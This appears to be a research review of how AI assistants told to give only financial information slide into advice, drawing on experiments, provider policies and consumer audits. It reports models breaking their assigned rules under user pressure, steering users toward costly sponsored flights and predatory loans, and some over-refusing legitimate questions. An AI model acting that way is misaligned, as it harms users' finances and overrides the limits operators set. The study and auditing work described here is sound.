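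A reminder can help a weak model refuse off-topic questions, but it can also make a model refuse legitimate ones. The researchers added a line after each user message telling the model to ignore the text above and focus on its system prompt. Llama-3.3 (70B) then refused 98.4% of off-topic questions, up from 69.7%, and still answered nearly everything within its scope. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused every off-topic question but answered only 56.6% of the legitimate ones, down from 96.7%. A firm could present the Gemini result as a success by reporting only the refusal rate.

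These scores are weak evidence of whether an assistant can give information without giving advice, because the off-topic questions came from multiple-choice exams. A bank assistant can decline a chemistry question by noticing that the subject has changed. Martin asks what two funds charge and then which one he should buy. Both questions are about the same funds and use nearly the same words, but the assistant has to treat them differently.

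*AgentBoundary* (2026) comes closer in its design, though it concerns AI agents that use software tools rather than financial advice. Its matched tasks have the same tools and workflow and differ only in the facts that determine whether an action is permitted. A model that always refuses or always agrees fails half of each set. A similar test for an information-only assistant could pair "which fund charges less?" with "which fund is right for me?"

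### Whether instructions weaken as a conversation goes on

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) compared 15 models' performance when they received a complete request at once and when the details arrived over several turns. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn conversations. The models lost some ability but more reliability, and they tended not to recover once they had made a mistake.

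This result measures how well models complete a task, though people often cite it as evidence that models forget their instructions. A model that loses track of earlier text might lose the instruction not to recommend, which would make it more likely to exceed its scope, or it might lose the user's age and savings, which would leave it less to base a personal recommendation on.

The cause is also in dispute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants. That would be a problem for an information-only assistant, which constantly has to judge whether the user wants a fact or a verdict. Training does seem to help. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used it to bring fairly small models back to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance,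 though they note that even frontier models still do worse in multi-turn conversations.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models moved away from an assigned role, including one that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. A common explanation is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes, so it has less influence on each new reply. *Drift No More?* (2025) disputes that drift grows steadily, and treats it as a random process that settles around some level. If that is right, an assistant that has kept to its assigned scope for ten turns is not necessarily about to leave it.

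Asking an assistant about its rules is a poor check on whether it follows them. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) defines a measure called "knows but violates" for conversations in which a model breaks its constraints even though it can restate them with at least 80% accuracy. An assistant could likewise make a recommendation to a user and then immediately say, correctly, that its instructions forbid recommendations.

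### Users who press for a verdict

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of ordinary pressure. One language model played a persistent but not malicious user, such as a student with a quiz due in minutes. Each user had a background, a plausible problem and a reason to want something the assistant's role did not allow. Three models each played the assistant in five roles, with 240 conversations of up to eight turns for each combination, and another model judged every reply against four written rules.

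The financial adviser in this experiment was allowed to recommend investments only after learning about the client's goals, finances and attitude to risk. In one retirement conversation, the assistant told a client to put $500,000 into a high-yield savings account and sell other assets without properly establishing any of these. The tutor and the job interviewer are closer to an assistant meant to give only information, because both had to withhold what the user was asking for.

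| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser: understand the client before recommending | 37.3% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Tutor: never give the final answer | 83.6% | 27.8% | 40.8% |
| Interviewer: don't reveal the scoring or write the candidate's answer | 81.1% | 11.1% | 19.0% |

The figures are the share of conversations with at least one clear breach. All three models broke the tutor's rule in more conversations than the adviser's. Ghate and colleagues suggest that models break a rule when it conflicts with what the user wants, because developers have trained them to be helpful. In one tutoring session the assistant wrote "Let's walk through two specific examples" and then solved the student's quiz. The reply sounded like tutoring but gave away the answer, much as a reply can begin "I can't give financial advice, but" and then make a recommendation.

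These percentages don't estimate how often breaches happen with real users, because the software searched for situations that cause them and spent up to 60% of each later round on variations of those that had already worked. The users were also simulated, although human raters found 87% of their messages acceptably natural. The judging seems sound for clear breaches by the adviser, on which the judge agreed with human annotators about 95% of the time. The experiment does show that a user can cause a breach without trickery. An ordinary deadline and some persistence were often enough, though the best models did much better than the worst.

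### Steering towards a sponsored product

An operator can write a commercial interest into the system prompt. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines. The model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at roughly half the price.

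Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan to 71% of users whose request made it relevant. All these assistants were allowed to make recommendations, so none exceeded its scope by doing so. But a bank that tells its assistant to "mention our own funds where appropriate" encourages it in much the same way, and an assistant that responds by dwelling on those funds could be making the kind of implied recommendation that ESMA calls special emphasis.

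Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. When the prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders and the user described being in financial distress, the open-weight models mentioned a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers counted mentions by searching the replies for lenders' names and similar phrases. This method would also count warnings against a lender, but a check of 30 replies by hand suggested that this hardly affected the total.

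A simple defence also worked in the flight test. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero. The table works much like the neutral sentence in Martin's conversation, and a firm could provide it automatically, without customers having to ask. It would probably help less with funds, because a table makes it obvious that one of two similar flights costs twice as much, and funds seldom differ so plainly.

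An assistant can steer users toward certain products without being instructed to. In *CAVEAT* (2026), an AI agent shopped on a simulated website whose layout favoured certain products. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time on the plain site and 63.3% of the time when the site had sponsored placements. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. An assistant that looks up funds on a comparison website might therefore present the website's commercial ranking as its own selection, even if the assistant's maker has no interest in the result.

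People respond to this kind of steering too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), readers chose an eBook with the help of a chatbot that either listed sponsored titles first with neutral descriptions or tried to persuade them to buy one. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), active persuasion substantially increased the choice of sponsored books compared with an ordinary search page. But when the 2,012 participants could swap their book for a dollar, there was no significant sign that the persuaded ones valued theirs less, though the stakes were lower than in choosing a pension.

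### Few experiments measure financial recommendations directly

None of the results so far shows how often an assistant told to give financial information but not advice makes a recommendation anyway. Experiments in finance have mostly measured other things. *ShiJianBench* (2026) scores the quality of investment advice, and *FinGuard* (2026) checks whether models help people break financial rules. *EADC* (2026), a test of legal compliance, does treat an AI standing in for a certified investment adviser as a violation, but this is one item in a much broader set.

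The closest test examines a classifier that detects advice, not the assistant itself. In *Between the Lines* (2026), Li, Williams and colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock generated conversations between customers and chatbots. In some, the assistant moved step by step towards explicit advice, while in others each reply looked harmless and the advice emerged only from the whole conversation. The researchers then had a language model classify which conversations contained investment advice, with and without six labelled examples of similar conversations.

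| How the advice appeared | Length | Detected without examples | Detected with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 5 turns | 92% | 92% |
| Step by step | 10 turns | 75% | 83% |
| Spread across replies | 5 turns | 54% | 83% |
| Spread across replies | 10 turns | 42% | 84% |

Without examples, the classifier missed more than half of the advice that was spread across longer conversations, and its wrong answers often came with high confidence. With examples, it still missed about one case in six. The team didn't report how often it flagged conversations that contained no advice, so a firm couldn't tell from these figures how many customers would lose a legitimate answer.

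The low figures may also partly understate the classifier's performance, because a language model, not a lawyer, decided which conversations contained advice. In the published example of spread-out advice, the assistant explains credit risk, yields and diversification in bonds and never mentions a particular product. Under ESMA's tests that would be generic advice at most, so a classifier that did not flag the conversation might have been right. Li and colleagues say that their categories are not a legal definition.

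These experiments all predate the leading models of December 2026, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models. Current models probably refuse plainly off-topic questions at least as well as GPT-5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol's performance gives less reason to assume that they resist commercial steering. Whether they follow rules against giving users what they ask for is harder to predict, because the experiment that involved pressing models did not include any company's strongest model.

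### How to measure drift

A direct experiment would give an assistant a realistic information-only prompt, let simulated or real customers talk to it for as long as they liked, and ask human judges to assess the transcripts. The judges shouldn't know which assistant wrote a transcript, what instructions it had or what result the experimenter expects. They would apply ESMA's five tests separately and mark the first reply at which the answer to all five is yes.

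The experimenter could easily check the readers' accuracy by mixing in cases published by regulators, whose correct classification is known. It would also be easy to give half the readers transcripts without the opening disclaimer. If those readers found many more recommendations, the disclaimer would be affecting the judgement of people whose job is to disregard it.

Readers will disagree, and the amount of disagreement is worth publishing. In the experiment by Ghate and colleagues, human annotators gave the same rating 77% of the time overall and 91% of the time on whether there was a clear breach. Readers would presumably agree that "Larkfield World fits you better" is a breach and disagree about emphasis.

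A large experiment would need a model to do most of the reading, with people checking a random sample of both what it passes and what it flags, because errors in automated judging can go unnoticed. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight experiment, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, although the original results implied about 65%. Their judging model had used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned blank verdicts, which the software recorded as "unclear".

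Paired profiles test whether a customer's circumstances changed the assistant's reply. Blind readers can only judge whether the reply looks tailored. In each pair, two customers ask the same question about the same products and differ only in what they say about themselves. If neither has chosen a criterion and the assistant ranks the products differently for each, it has used their circumstances to rank them.

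Suppose Martin, 41, who won't need his £16,000 for fifteen years, and Ruth, 63, who needs hers in three, both ask what they should know about the two Larkfield funds. The experimenter runs each conversation 100 times, swaps the order of the funds in the question, and records which fund the reply favours, if any. If the assistant favours Larkfield World in 80 of Martin's conversations and 35 of Ruth's, the gap of 45 percentage points is strong evidence of tailoring, because with samples of this size chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 points only one time in twenty.

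Wu and colleagues have already run a similar experiment. On average, the models they tested recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose details suggested they were well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. The gap ranged from 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. These users had asked for a recommendation, so the models were allowed to tailor their answers, but the same method would reveal tailoring in an assistant that claimed not to recommend.

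The result of an experiment can depend heavily on which fact about the user it varies. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and told them to build portfolios from 20 products. They varied age, income, savings and other characteristics almost independently to estimate how much each affected the result. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used a wider range of facts. An experimenter who varied only income might wrongly conclude that an assistant never tailors its answers, even if it would have changed its ranking for anyone who said they were cautious.

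A clean result on paired profiles also doesn't rule out other kinds of advice. An assistant that recommends the Larkfield World fund to everybody would pass. So would the Westpac callers, who gave personal advice without really considering anyone's circumstances. Experiments therefore need both the paired test and the blind readers.

### What a small chance per turn adds up to

Even a low rate of giving advice can matter in a long conversation. Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance of making a recommendation in any one reply. The chance that it makes none in 20 replies is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one. If the same assistant were tested only on single questions, it would appear to keep to its assigned scope 98% of the time.

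This calculation assumes that earlier replies don't change the chance in the next one. That is unlikely to be true, so the result could be too high or too low.

| Assumption about each turn | Chance of at least one crossing in 20 turns |
|---|---|
| 2% every time | 33% |
| 2% for the first ten turns, then 4% as the instruction weakens or the user presses harder | 46% |
| 20% for one user in ten, and no risk for everyone else | 10% |

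The last row has the same 2% average as the first, but the risk falls on a small group of users who push for a recommendation or ask questions that tend to lead to one, and nearly all of them eventually get it.

In the results from Ghate and colleagues, first breaches seem to come mostly early in a conversation rather than at a steady rate. With Qwen3-32B as the financial adviser, 18% of conversations had a clear breach of the rule under test by the second turn. If the risk had continued at that rate, about 50% would have had one by the seventh turn, but only 33% did. Among conversations with no breach so far, the chance of one fell from about 7% at turn three to between 1% and 2% at turn seven. The conversations lasted only eight turns, so these figures can't show whether the risk rises again after thirty.

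Experimenters should therefore run whole conversations of realistic length and report the share that contain a recommendation, instead of estimating that share from single replies. The simple formula still shows how demanding the promise is. To keep the chance of a recommendation below 1% over 20 independent turns, an assistant could make one no more than about once in 2,000 replies. A tester would need about 6,000 replies without a recommendation to be reasonably confident that the assistant had met that standard.

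## Audits of assistants in public use, against what their providers promise

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the limit and then tests whether the model follows it. An auditor who tests ChatGPT or Gemini as the public uses them must first work out what the provider said its assistant would do, which can be difficult. OpenAI's rule against "tailored advice that requires a license", for example, applies to the company's customers, not to what ChatGPT tells them.

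### OpenAI's rule for its customers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* set out what people may do with its products. A copy printed on 3 October 2025 prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and gave legal and medical advice as examples. OpenAI's changelog dates the update to 29 October and describes it as a single set of policies for all its products.

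ChatGPT would still answer such questions, although a quick reader of that sentence might have thought otherwise. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note to clients, explained that the tools would work as before and that users could still ask about legal, medical and financial matters. The firm saw the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* took a similar view, describing disclaimers about legal advice as one way that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all shift liability to users.

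The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, is clearer about whom it binds. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It drops the legal and medical examples and adds that customers may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A separate item bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including insurance, credit and financial activities.

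The woman who asks ChatGPT about her £20,000 breaks no rule under this policy, and OpenAI has promised her nothing about the answer. A start-up that used OpenAI's models to tell her which fund to buy would need to involve a licensed professional. The policy doesn't specify whether that person must read each answer or could approve the system once.

The word "tailored" also leaves a gap in Britain. An unauthorised business's opinion on a named fund can count as regulated advice under Article 53(1) even if it isn't tailored to anyone. OpenAI's rule on tailored advice would not cover that opinion, although its general ban on illicit activities might.

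### The behaviour OpenAI wants from its models

A different OpenAI document, the Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version already contained a rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which appears in the outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should give the user information on legal, medical and financial matters but not "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It should also include a short disclaimer, a suggestion to seek licensed help, or both.

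What OpenAI's rule allows depends largely on the word "definitive". An assistant could say "these funds might be suitable for you" and plausibly comply, because the wording is tentative, but ESMA treats that statement as investment advice if the other tests are met.

In one example in the Spec, a user asks whether to buy stock in a company called Acme. In the answer that OpenAI marks as compliant, the assistant says it can't give direct financial advice, but adds that broad index funds serve most people's goals better than individual stocks. It also suggests a licensed professional and offers to set out the cases for and against Acme. In the answer marked as a violation, the assistant says that it isn't a licensed adviser and can't say whether to buy a specific stock, and mentions only that the decision involves goals, timeline and risk tolerance. OpenAI presumably rejected this second answer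 because it is so little help, even though it carries less legal risk.

The approved answer is close to the advice line. A general preference for index funds is normally generic advice, but this user asked about one stock, so the remark is a reason not to buy it. Both ESMA and the FCA count a suggestion not to buy as a suggestion about a particular investment. The answer uses no facts about the user, so it probably fails the personal-fit test, but Article 53(1) has no such test. A British lawyer could reasonably argue either way about an unauthorised provider whose assistant gave this answer.

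The rule is also only a default. OpenAI places it at the "developer" level, so a company building a product on the model can change it, though an ordinary user can't. This is sensible if the company is an authorised adviser whose staff check the output. Because companies can change the rule, a test of ChatGPT is weak evidence about any other product that runs on the same model.

OpenAI revised the Spec twice in the second half of 2026. In August it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the document around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a way to help models use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. One of the values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom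 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI seems unlikely to have reversed its approach to regulated subjects.

The October guidance on context, which covers how a model should use past conversations and memories, may matter more for the line between information and advice than the five values do. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, and should work the information in "silently or naturally" when possible. Suppose Martin told an assistant last month that he won't need his £16,000 for fifteen years, and today asks it to compare the two Larkfield funds. The assistant could let the fifteen years shape the comparison without mentioning them. The comparison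 would then be tailored to Martin, but it would look neutral to him and to an auditor who read only today's transcript.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version of the Spec, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. In OpenAI's own tests, published on its alignment blog, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover every subject in the Spec, so compliance on financial questions could be much higher or lower. A model that complied fully could still give answers like the one about Acme.

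### What other providers have committed to

According to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, Google told the British consumer group Which? that Gemini "goes a step further" when users raise sensitive subjects such as law, health or money, and suggests that they see a qualified professional. Outsiders can check that promise. Microsoft told Which? in 2026 that its AI services are not designed or intended to replace professional advice, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT "isn't a substitute for a licensed financial adviser". Those two statements describe what the products are for, so an auditor could find many recommendations in the transcripts without contradicting either of them.

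Anthropic's main behaviour document, the Claude Constitution, emphasises character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the principles and rules in OpenAI's Spec. An auditor can judge a ChatGPT answer fairly quickly by comparing it with the Acme example. To check Claude against its constitution, the auditor would have to decide whether an answer showed good judgement, and reasonable people would disagree about that more often.

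| Provider and source | Commitment | Could a transcript show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Customers may not offer tools that give tailored advice needing a licence without a professional | Yes, by the customer |
| OpenAI, Model Spec of October 2025 | The model gives information without "definitive" advice, and adds a disclaimer or referral | Yes, if the advice is definitive |
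| Google, statement to Which? | Gemini recommends a professional on legal, medical and financial matters | Yes |
| Microsoft, statement to Which? | Its AI services are not meant to replace professional advice | No |
| Anthropic, disclaimers described by Bloomberg Government | Users bear more of the liability for relying on legal answers | No |

None of these commitments rules out recommendations. Gemini could tell someone to buy a named fund and then suggest seeing an adviser without Google breaking its commitment. The stricter promise appears in the assistants' own answers, in sentences such as "I can't give financial advice", and OpenAI's approved answer about Acme contains nearly those words. The answers of an assistant trained on such examples will contain a stricter promise than its maker has made.

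### Which?'s two tests

Which? ran the larger of its tests in September 2025, putting 40 common questions to six tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results), Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Each area included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. The researchers used a clean browser every time. Which? experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, then marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility.

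The test produced 228 answers. AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the questions, and 40 answers from each of the other five tools would bring the total to 228, so each tool seems to have answered each question once. According to the press release from Which?, Perplexity came top with 71%, followed by AI Overviews (70%), Gemini (69%), Copilot (68%), ChatGPT (64%) and Meta AI (55%).

The question "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" contained one of the planted mistakes, because the allowance was £20,000. Readers can use Laughlin's account of the answers to judge whether they were accurate separately from whether they gave advice.

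| Tool | Noticed the wrong allowance | Suggested how to invest |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | Yes, for the £25,000 |
| Copilot | No | Yes, for the £25,000 |
| Gemini | Yes | Not reported |
| Meta AI | Yes | Yes, at least for the extra £5,000 |
| Perplexity | Yes | Yes, at least for the extra £5,000 |

Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the error but still suggested investments. Which? counted these suggestions in the tools' favour, which is fair for a test of helpfulness. It didn't report whether any tool named a particular fund, so some or all of the answers may have been generic advice.

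PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* reports, citing *The Guardian*, that ChatGPT and Copilot told users they could invest £25,000 in an ISA. This is almost certainly the Which? result, but the article omits that the researchers had supplied the wrong figure. Someone collecting evidence could easily count the result twice.

The test is also relevant to Google's promise about referrals. Laughlin writes that the team was surprised how infrequently the tools suggested a registered professional on legal and financial questions. When asked about a builder who does a bad job or keeps a deposit, Gemini advised withholding money, which Which? warns could put the customer in breach of contract. It also didn't suggest taking legal advice before going to the small claims court. This is only one answer, and Which? published no referral rate for any tool, but Google didn't qualify its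 description of Gemini with a word like "usually", so even one missing referral counts against it.

For *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Which? tested the free versions of five AI tools in 2026 on 15 personal finance questions that it chose from search trends. It gave each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, using a marking scheme based partly on HELM, a Stanford University framework for evaluating language models.

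| Tool | Overall | Ethical responsibility | Accuracy | Clarity and context | Honesty | Relevance and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 68% | 69% | 67% | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| Copilot | 66% | 60% | 66% | 71% | 69% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 63% | 60% | 61% | 63% | 69% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 60% | 54% | 58% | 66% | 65% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 60% | 47% | 58% | 68% | 69% | 56% |

Perplexity went from first place to joint last between the two tests. This doesn't show that it got worse, because the questions, the criteria and probably the models had changed. It does suggest that a difference of a few percentage points in one of these tables is a poor reason to choose an assistant.

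The tools differ most on ethical responsibility, the criterion closest to the line between information and advice. Gemini scored highest, which fits Google's claim that it takes extra care, and the expert who marked its answer on equity release (ways of getting cash out of a home without selling up) praised its clear warnings. But a tool might lose marks here either for giving overconfident advice or for giving sound information without mentioning a professional, and the score doesn't separate the two.

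None of the five criteria covers whether the assistant recommended anything, and the marking may reward some behaviour that leads to recommendations. When asked how much the user could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while the two Google tools initially asked only for salary. Which? presented such questions as a strength because they allow a more tailored answer, but they also gather the facts that make a later preference for one product look personal. An assistant that kept strictly to information would probably lose marks for usefulness, and one that gave a good personal recommendation with a warning could score very well.

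The tools often failed at giving information too. ChatGPT invented a savings product when asked for the best rates. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Several answers to a request for investment tips left out the risks, or the usual guidance to hold shares for at least five years, which is the same kind of omission that got annuity sellers into trouble.

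Some answers also showed signs of commercial steering. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to tax-refund companies known for high fees while discussing the free government tool. In 2026, Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a sponsored link to a company offering to buy it for cash. An outsider can't tell whether the tax-refund links also reflected commercial steering or came from poor search results.

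Google objected that the 15 queries in the second test were not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own testing with search switched on had produced different results. Both objections are reasonable, and they apply equally to using the good answers in these tests as evidence that an assistant is safe.

### Asking what to do with £16,000

Sky News asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini what to do with £16,000, roughly the average savings of a UK adult. FinTech Global's *AI financial advice boom exposes a dangerous advice gap*, which relays an analysis by the financial technology company Ortec Finance, reports that the chatbots suggested familiar funds without meaningful context and handled diversification inconsistently. They sometimes recommended products that contradicted the strategy they had just described.

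If that account is right, the assistants named products for someone who had told them very little. Naming a fund in reply to "what should I do with this money?" would meet ESMA's recommendation and particular-product tests. It might also meet the personal-fit test, depending on how the assistant worded the suggestion and what else the user had said. The mismatch between strategy and product matters too, because an assistant that explains caution well and then names a volatile fund may be more persuasive than one that explains nothing.

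The trial supports only a modest conclusion. FinTech Global gives no transcripts, number of runs or scoring method, and Ortec Finance cites the trial in arguing for targeted support from authorised firms. The question was also an outright request for a recommendation, so it tests whether an assistant will decline to advise when invited, and provides no evidence of drift from information into advice.

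Advice is sometimes better than a refusal. The Australian consumer group CHOICE earlier tested chatbots with questions that someone in financial trouble might ask a counsellor, including "I can't pay rent, what should I do?" Most people would want a definite suggestion in reply, such as calling the landlord or a free debt service before the payment is due. No investment product is involved, so a provider could allow such suggestions without the legal risk that comes with naming a fund.

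### How medical disclaimers disappeared

Finance has no published data on how assistants' behaviour has changed from year to year, but medicine has such data for disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) measured how often models included a medical disclaimer when they answered medical questions or interpreted images such as mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin.

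| Task | Earlier rate | Rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models answering medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Models interpreting medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

The share of medical answers with disclaimers fell from about one in four to fewer than one in a hundred. A few oddly worded questions could not explain such a large drop, and the image results show nearly the same drop over a shorter period.

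The study is less clear evidence of whether providers keep their promises. It concludes that disclaimers should indicate that the model is not a licensed provider, but OpenAI's October 2025 Spec accepts a referral to a professional instead. In the Spec's medical example, a user reports dizziness on standing up, and the approved answer explains the likely cause and when to see a doctor, without saying that the model isn't one. Depending on how the researchers treated referrals, an answer could follow OpenAI's rule and still count as having no disclaimer. ChatGPT also displays a general notice that users should check important facts, but a study of the model's answers would presumably miss it because the notice is separate from them.

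The average for each year also depends on which companies' models were sampled, so it can't show that any particular provider broke a promise. And a missing disclaimer doesn't turn information into advice. The finding matters here mainly because providers often cite reminders and referrals as a safeguard. In medicine, one form of that safeguard had almost disappeared from the answers by 2025, and users of those models would have had little reason to notice.

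The measurements stop in 2025, and no comparable count of later models seems to be public, so it is unknown whether disclaimers have since returned. OpenAI's section on being clear about capabilities and limits might have had some effect, but it dates from August 2026, after the measurements ended. Which?'s observation that referrals were infrequent on money and legal questions is consistent with the medical result, but it also dates from 2025 and includes no figure.

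### Linked accounts and banks' own assistants

No public audit seems to have tested an assistant connected to a user's bank or brokerage account. This is a serious gap, because a connection changes how the legal tests apply. A user who links her accounts gives the assistant her balances, debts and holdings so that it will use them. Under ESMA's approach, almost any recommendation it then made about a named investment would count as based on her circumstances, even if she had typed nothing about herself. The usual audit can't detect this. Which? could test unlinked assistants from a clean browser, but to test a linked one it would need working accounts with realistic transactions, ideally several sets that differed in one respect.

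Banks' and insurers' own assistants are nearly as hard for outsiders to examine. The FCA can demand their logs, but the public can't. A consumer group would need a real customer at each bank to run even the 15-question test.

Asking a firm's assistant about its instructions won't help much either. Under the October 2025 Spec, a model should keep the full text of a developer's instructions private by default and avoid confirming or denying that confidential ones exist. It should normally not apply hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user, except when the developer has explicitly marked them confidential. If a bank built its assistant on such a model, told it to mention the bank's own funds first, and marked that instruction confidential, a customer who asked why those funds kept coming up might get a polite refusal. An auditor would have to infer the instruction from the answers,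 by asking about many funds and counting how often each one appeared.

### What a single fresh question leaves out

Small samples are the easiest of these problems to quantify. If an auditor found recommendations in 5 of 15 answers, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 58%. If the auditor found none, the rate could still be nearly one in five. These ranges assume that the 15 questions are a random sample of what people ask, but Which? chose its questions deliberately. Asking each question 20 times would at least show how much an assistant's answers vary, but neither Which? test appears to have done that.

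Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI responded to the first Which? report by pointing to GPT-5 and to the second by pointing to GPT-5.5, and in July 2026 it began introducing GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider can nearly always say, usually correctly, that an audit tested an old model. The new model may have the same fault, but only asking it the same questions would show this. The standard changes too, since OpenAI revised the Spec in August and again in October.

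The lack of conversation history is probably the most serious limitation. Using a clean browser makes tests comparable, but it also means the assistant has no earlier information about the user. In the role-playing experiments by Ghate and colleagues, many breaches came only after the user had explained a problem and pushed for help. Which? reported little beyond first answers, apart from a follow-up about salary and deposit. Regular users have often told the assistant about a divorce, a redundancy or a pension long before they ask about a fund, and no published audit has tested its answers in that situation.

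## What users believe they are getting

A transcript records what an assistant wrote, but not how the user understood it. Surveys have mostly measured mistaken beliefs about regulation and compensation, which are easier to ask about than whether someone took a set of facts as a recommendation.

### Who thinks AI answers are regulated

In an FCA survey of current and would-be investors aged 18 to 40, run on 24 July 2026, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. The FCA gives no narrower base for the figure, so it appears to cover all 666 people in the sample. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* (2026) also reports it as a share of the whole sample. The figure is not a share of British adults, or of AI users, since some of the sample had never used AI for investing. A random sample of that size would have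 a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

The FCA also found that 32% expected compensation from the FSCS or the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. Both figures are a little ambiguous because the published summary doesn't give the wording of the questions. Respondents thinking of their own bank's assistant would have had good reason to believe that a regulator oversees it and that they could complain to the ombudsman.

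Yonder's *AI Consumer Research*, the April 2026 survey of 5,026 bank customers for the Mills Review, avoids this problem. It asked what people could do if something went wrong after they used "a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini" for advice about investment options. The possible answers included two formal routes: a right to complain to the provider and have it consider the complaint fairly, and the ombudsman. The correct answer was that neither route was open to them.

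| Answer | All consumers | People who have used AI | People who use AI for their finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither route is available (correct) | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| One or both routes are available | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Don't know | 39% | 33% | 20% |

People who use AI for their finances are about as likely as anyone else to know whether they have a route to redress. They are much less likely to say they don't know, and almost all of that difference consists of people who wrongly believe they have one. Using AI seems to have made people surer without making them better informed, but the survey can't establish that it caused this. People who already assume they are protected may instead be more willing to use AI for their finances, and 32% of consumers told Yonder that clear rules protecting them would make them more likely to do so.

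Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024), a study of 45 people for British regulators, suggests that the false belief comes from what people assume about financial regulation. Most participants had never thought about whether anyone regulates generative AI. When the researchers raised financial uses, participants reasoned that because finance is heavily regulated, AI in finance must be too. They expected the organisation offering the tool to put things right, and some expected it to refund their losses. That is a fair guess about a bank's assistant but not about ChatGPT. Participants in the FCA's focus groups in March 2026 made the same assumption, according to Mills, who calls the danger "unprotected reliance".

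### Trust depends on the question

In a survey, 26% of consumers called general-purpose AI tools completely or somewhat reliable as a source of financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% called the tools reliable. Mills describes the 26% as consumers who trust the tools for financial advice, but the survey question was about reliability.

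The FCA's figure for its younger sample was much higher, with 56% trusting AI tools. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because the FCA's was about trust and covered people under 41 with an interest in investing, while the other was about reliability and covered nearly the whole adult population.

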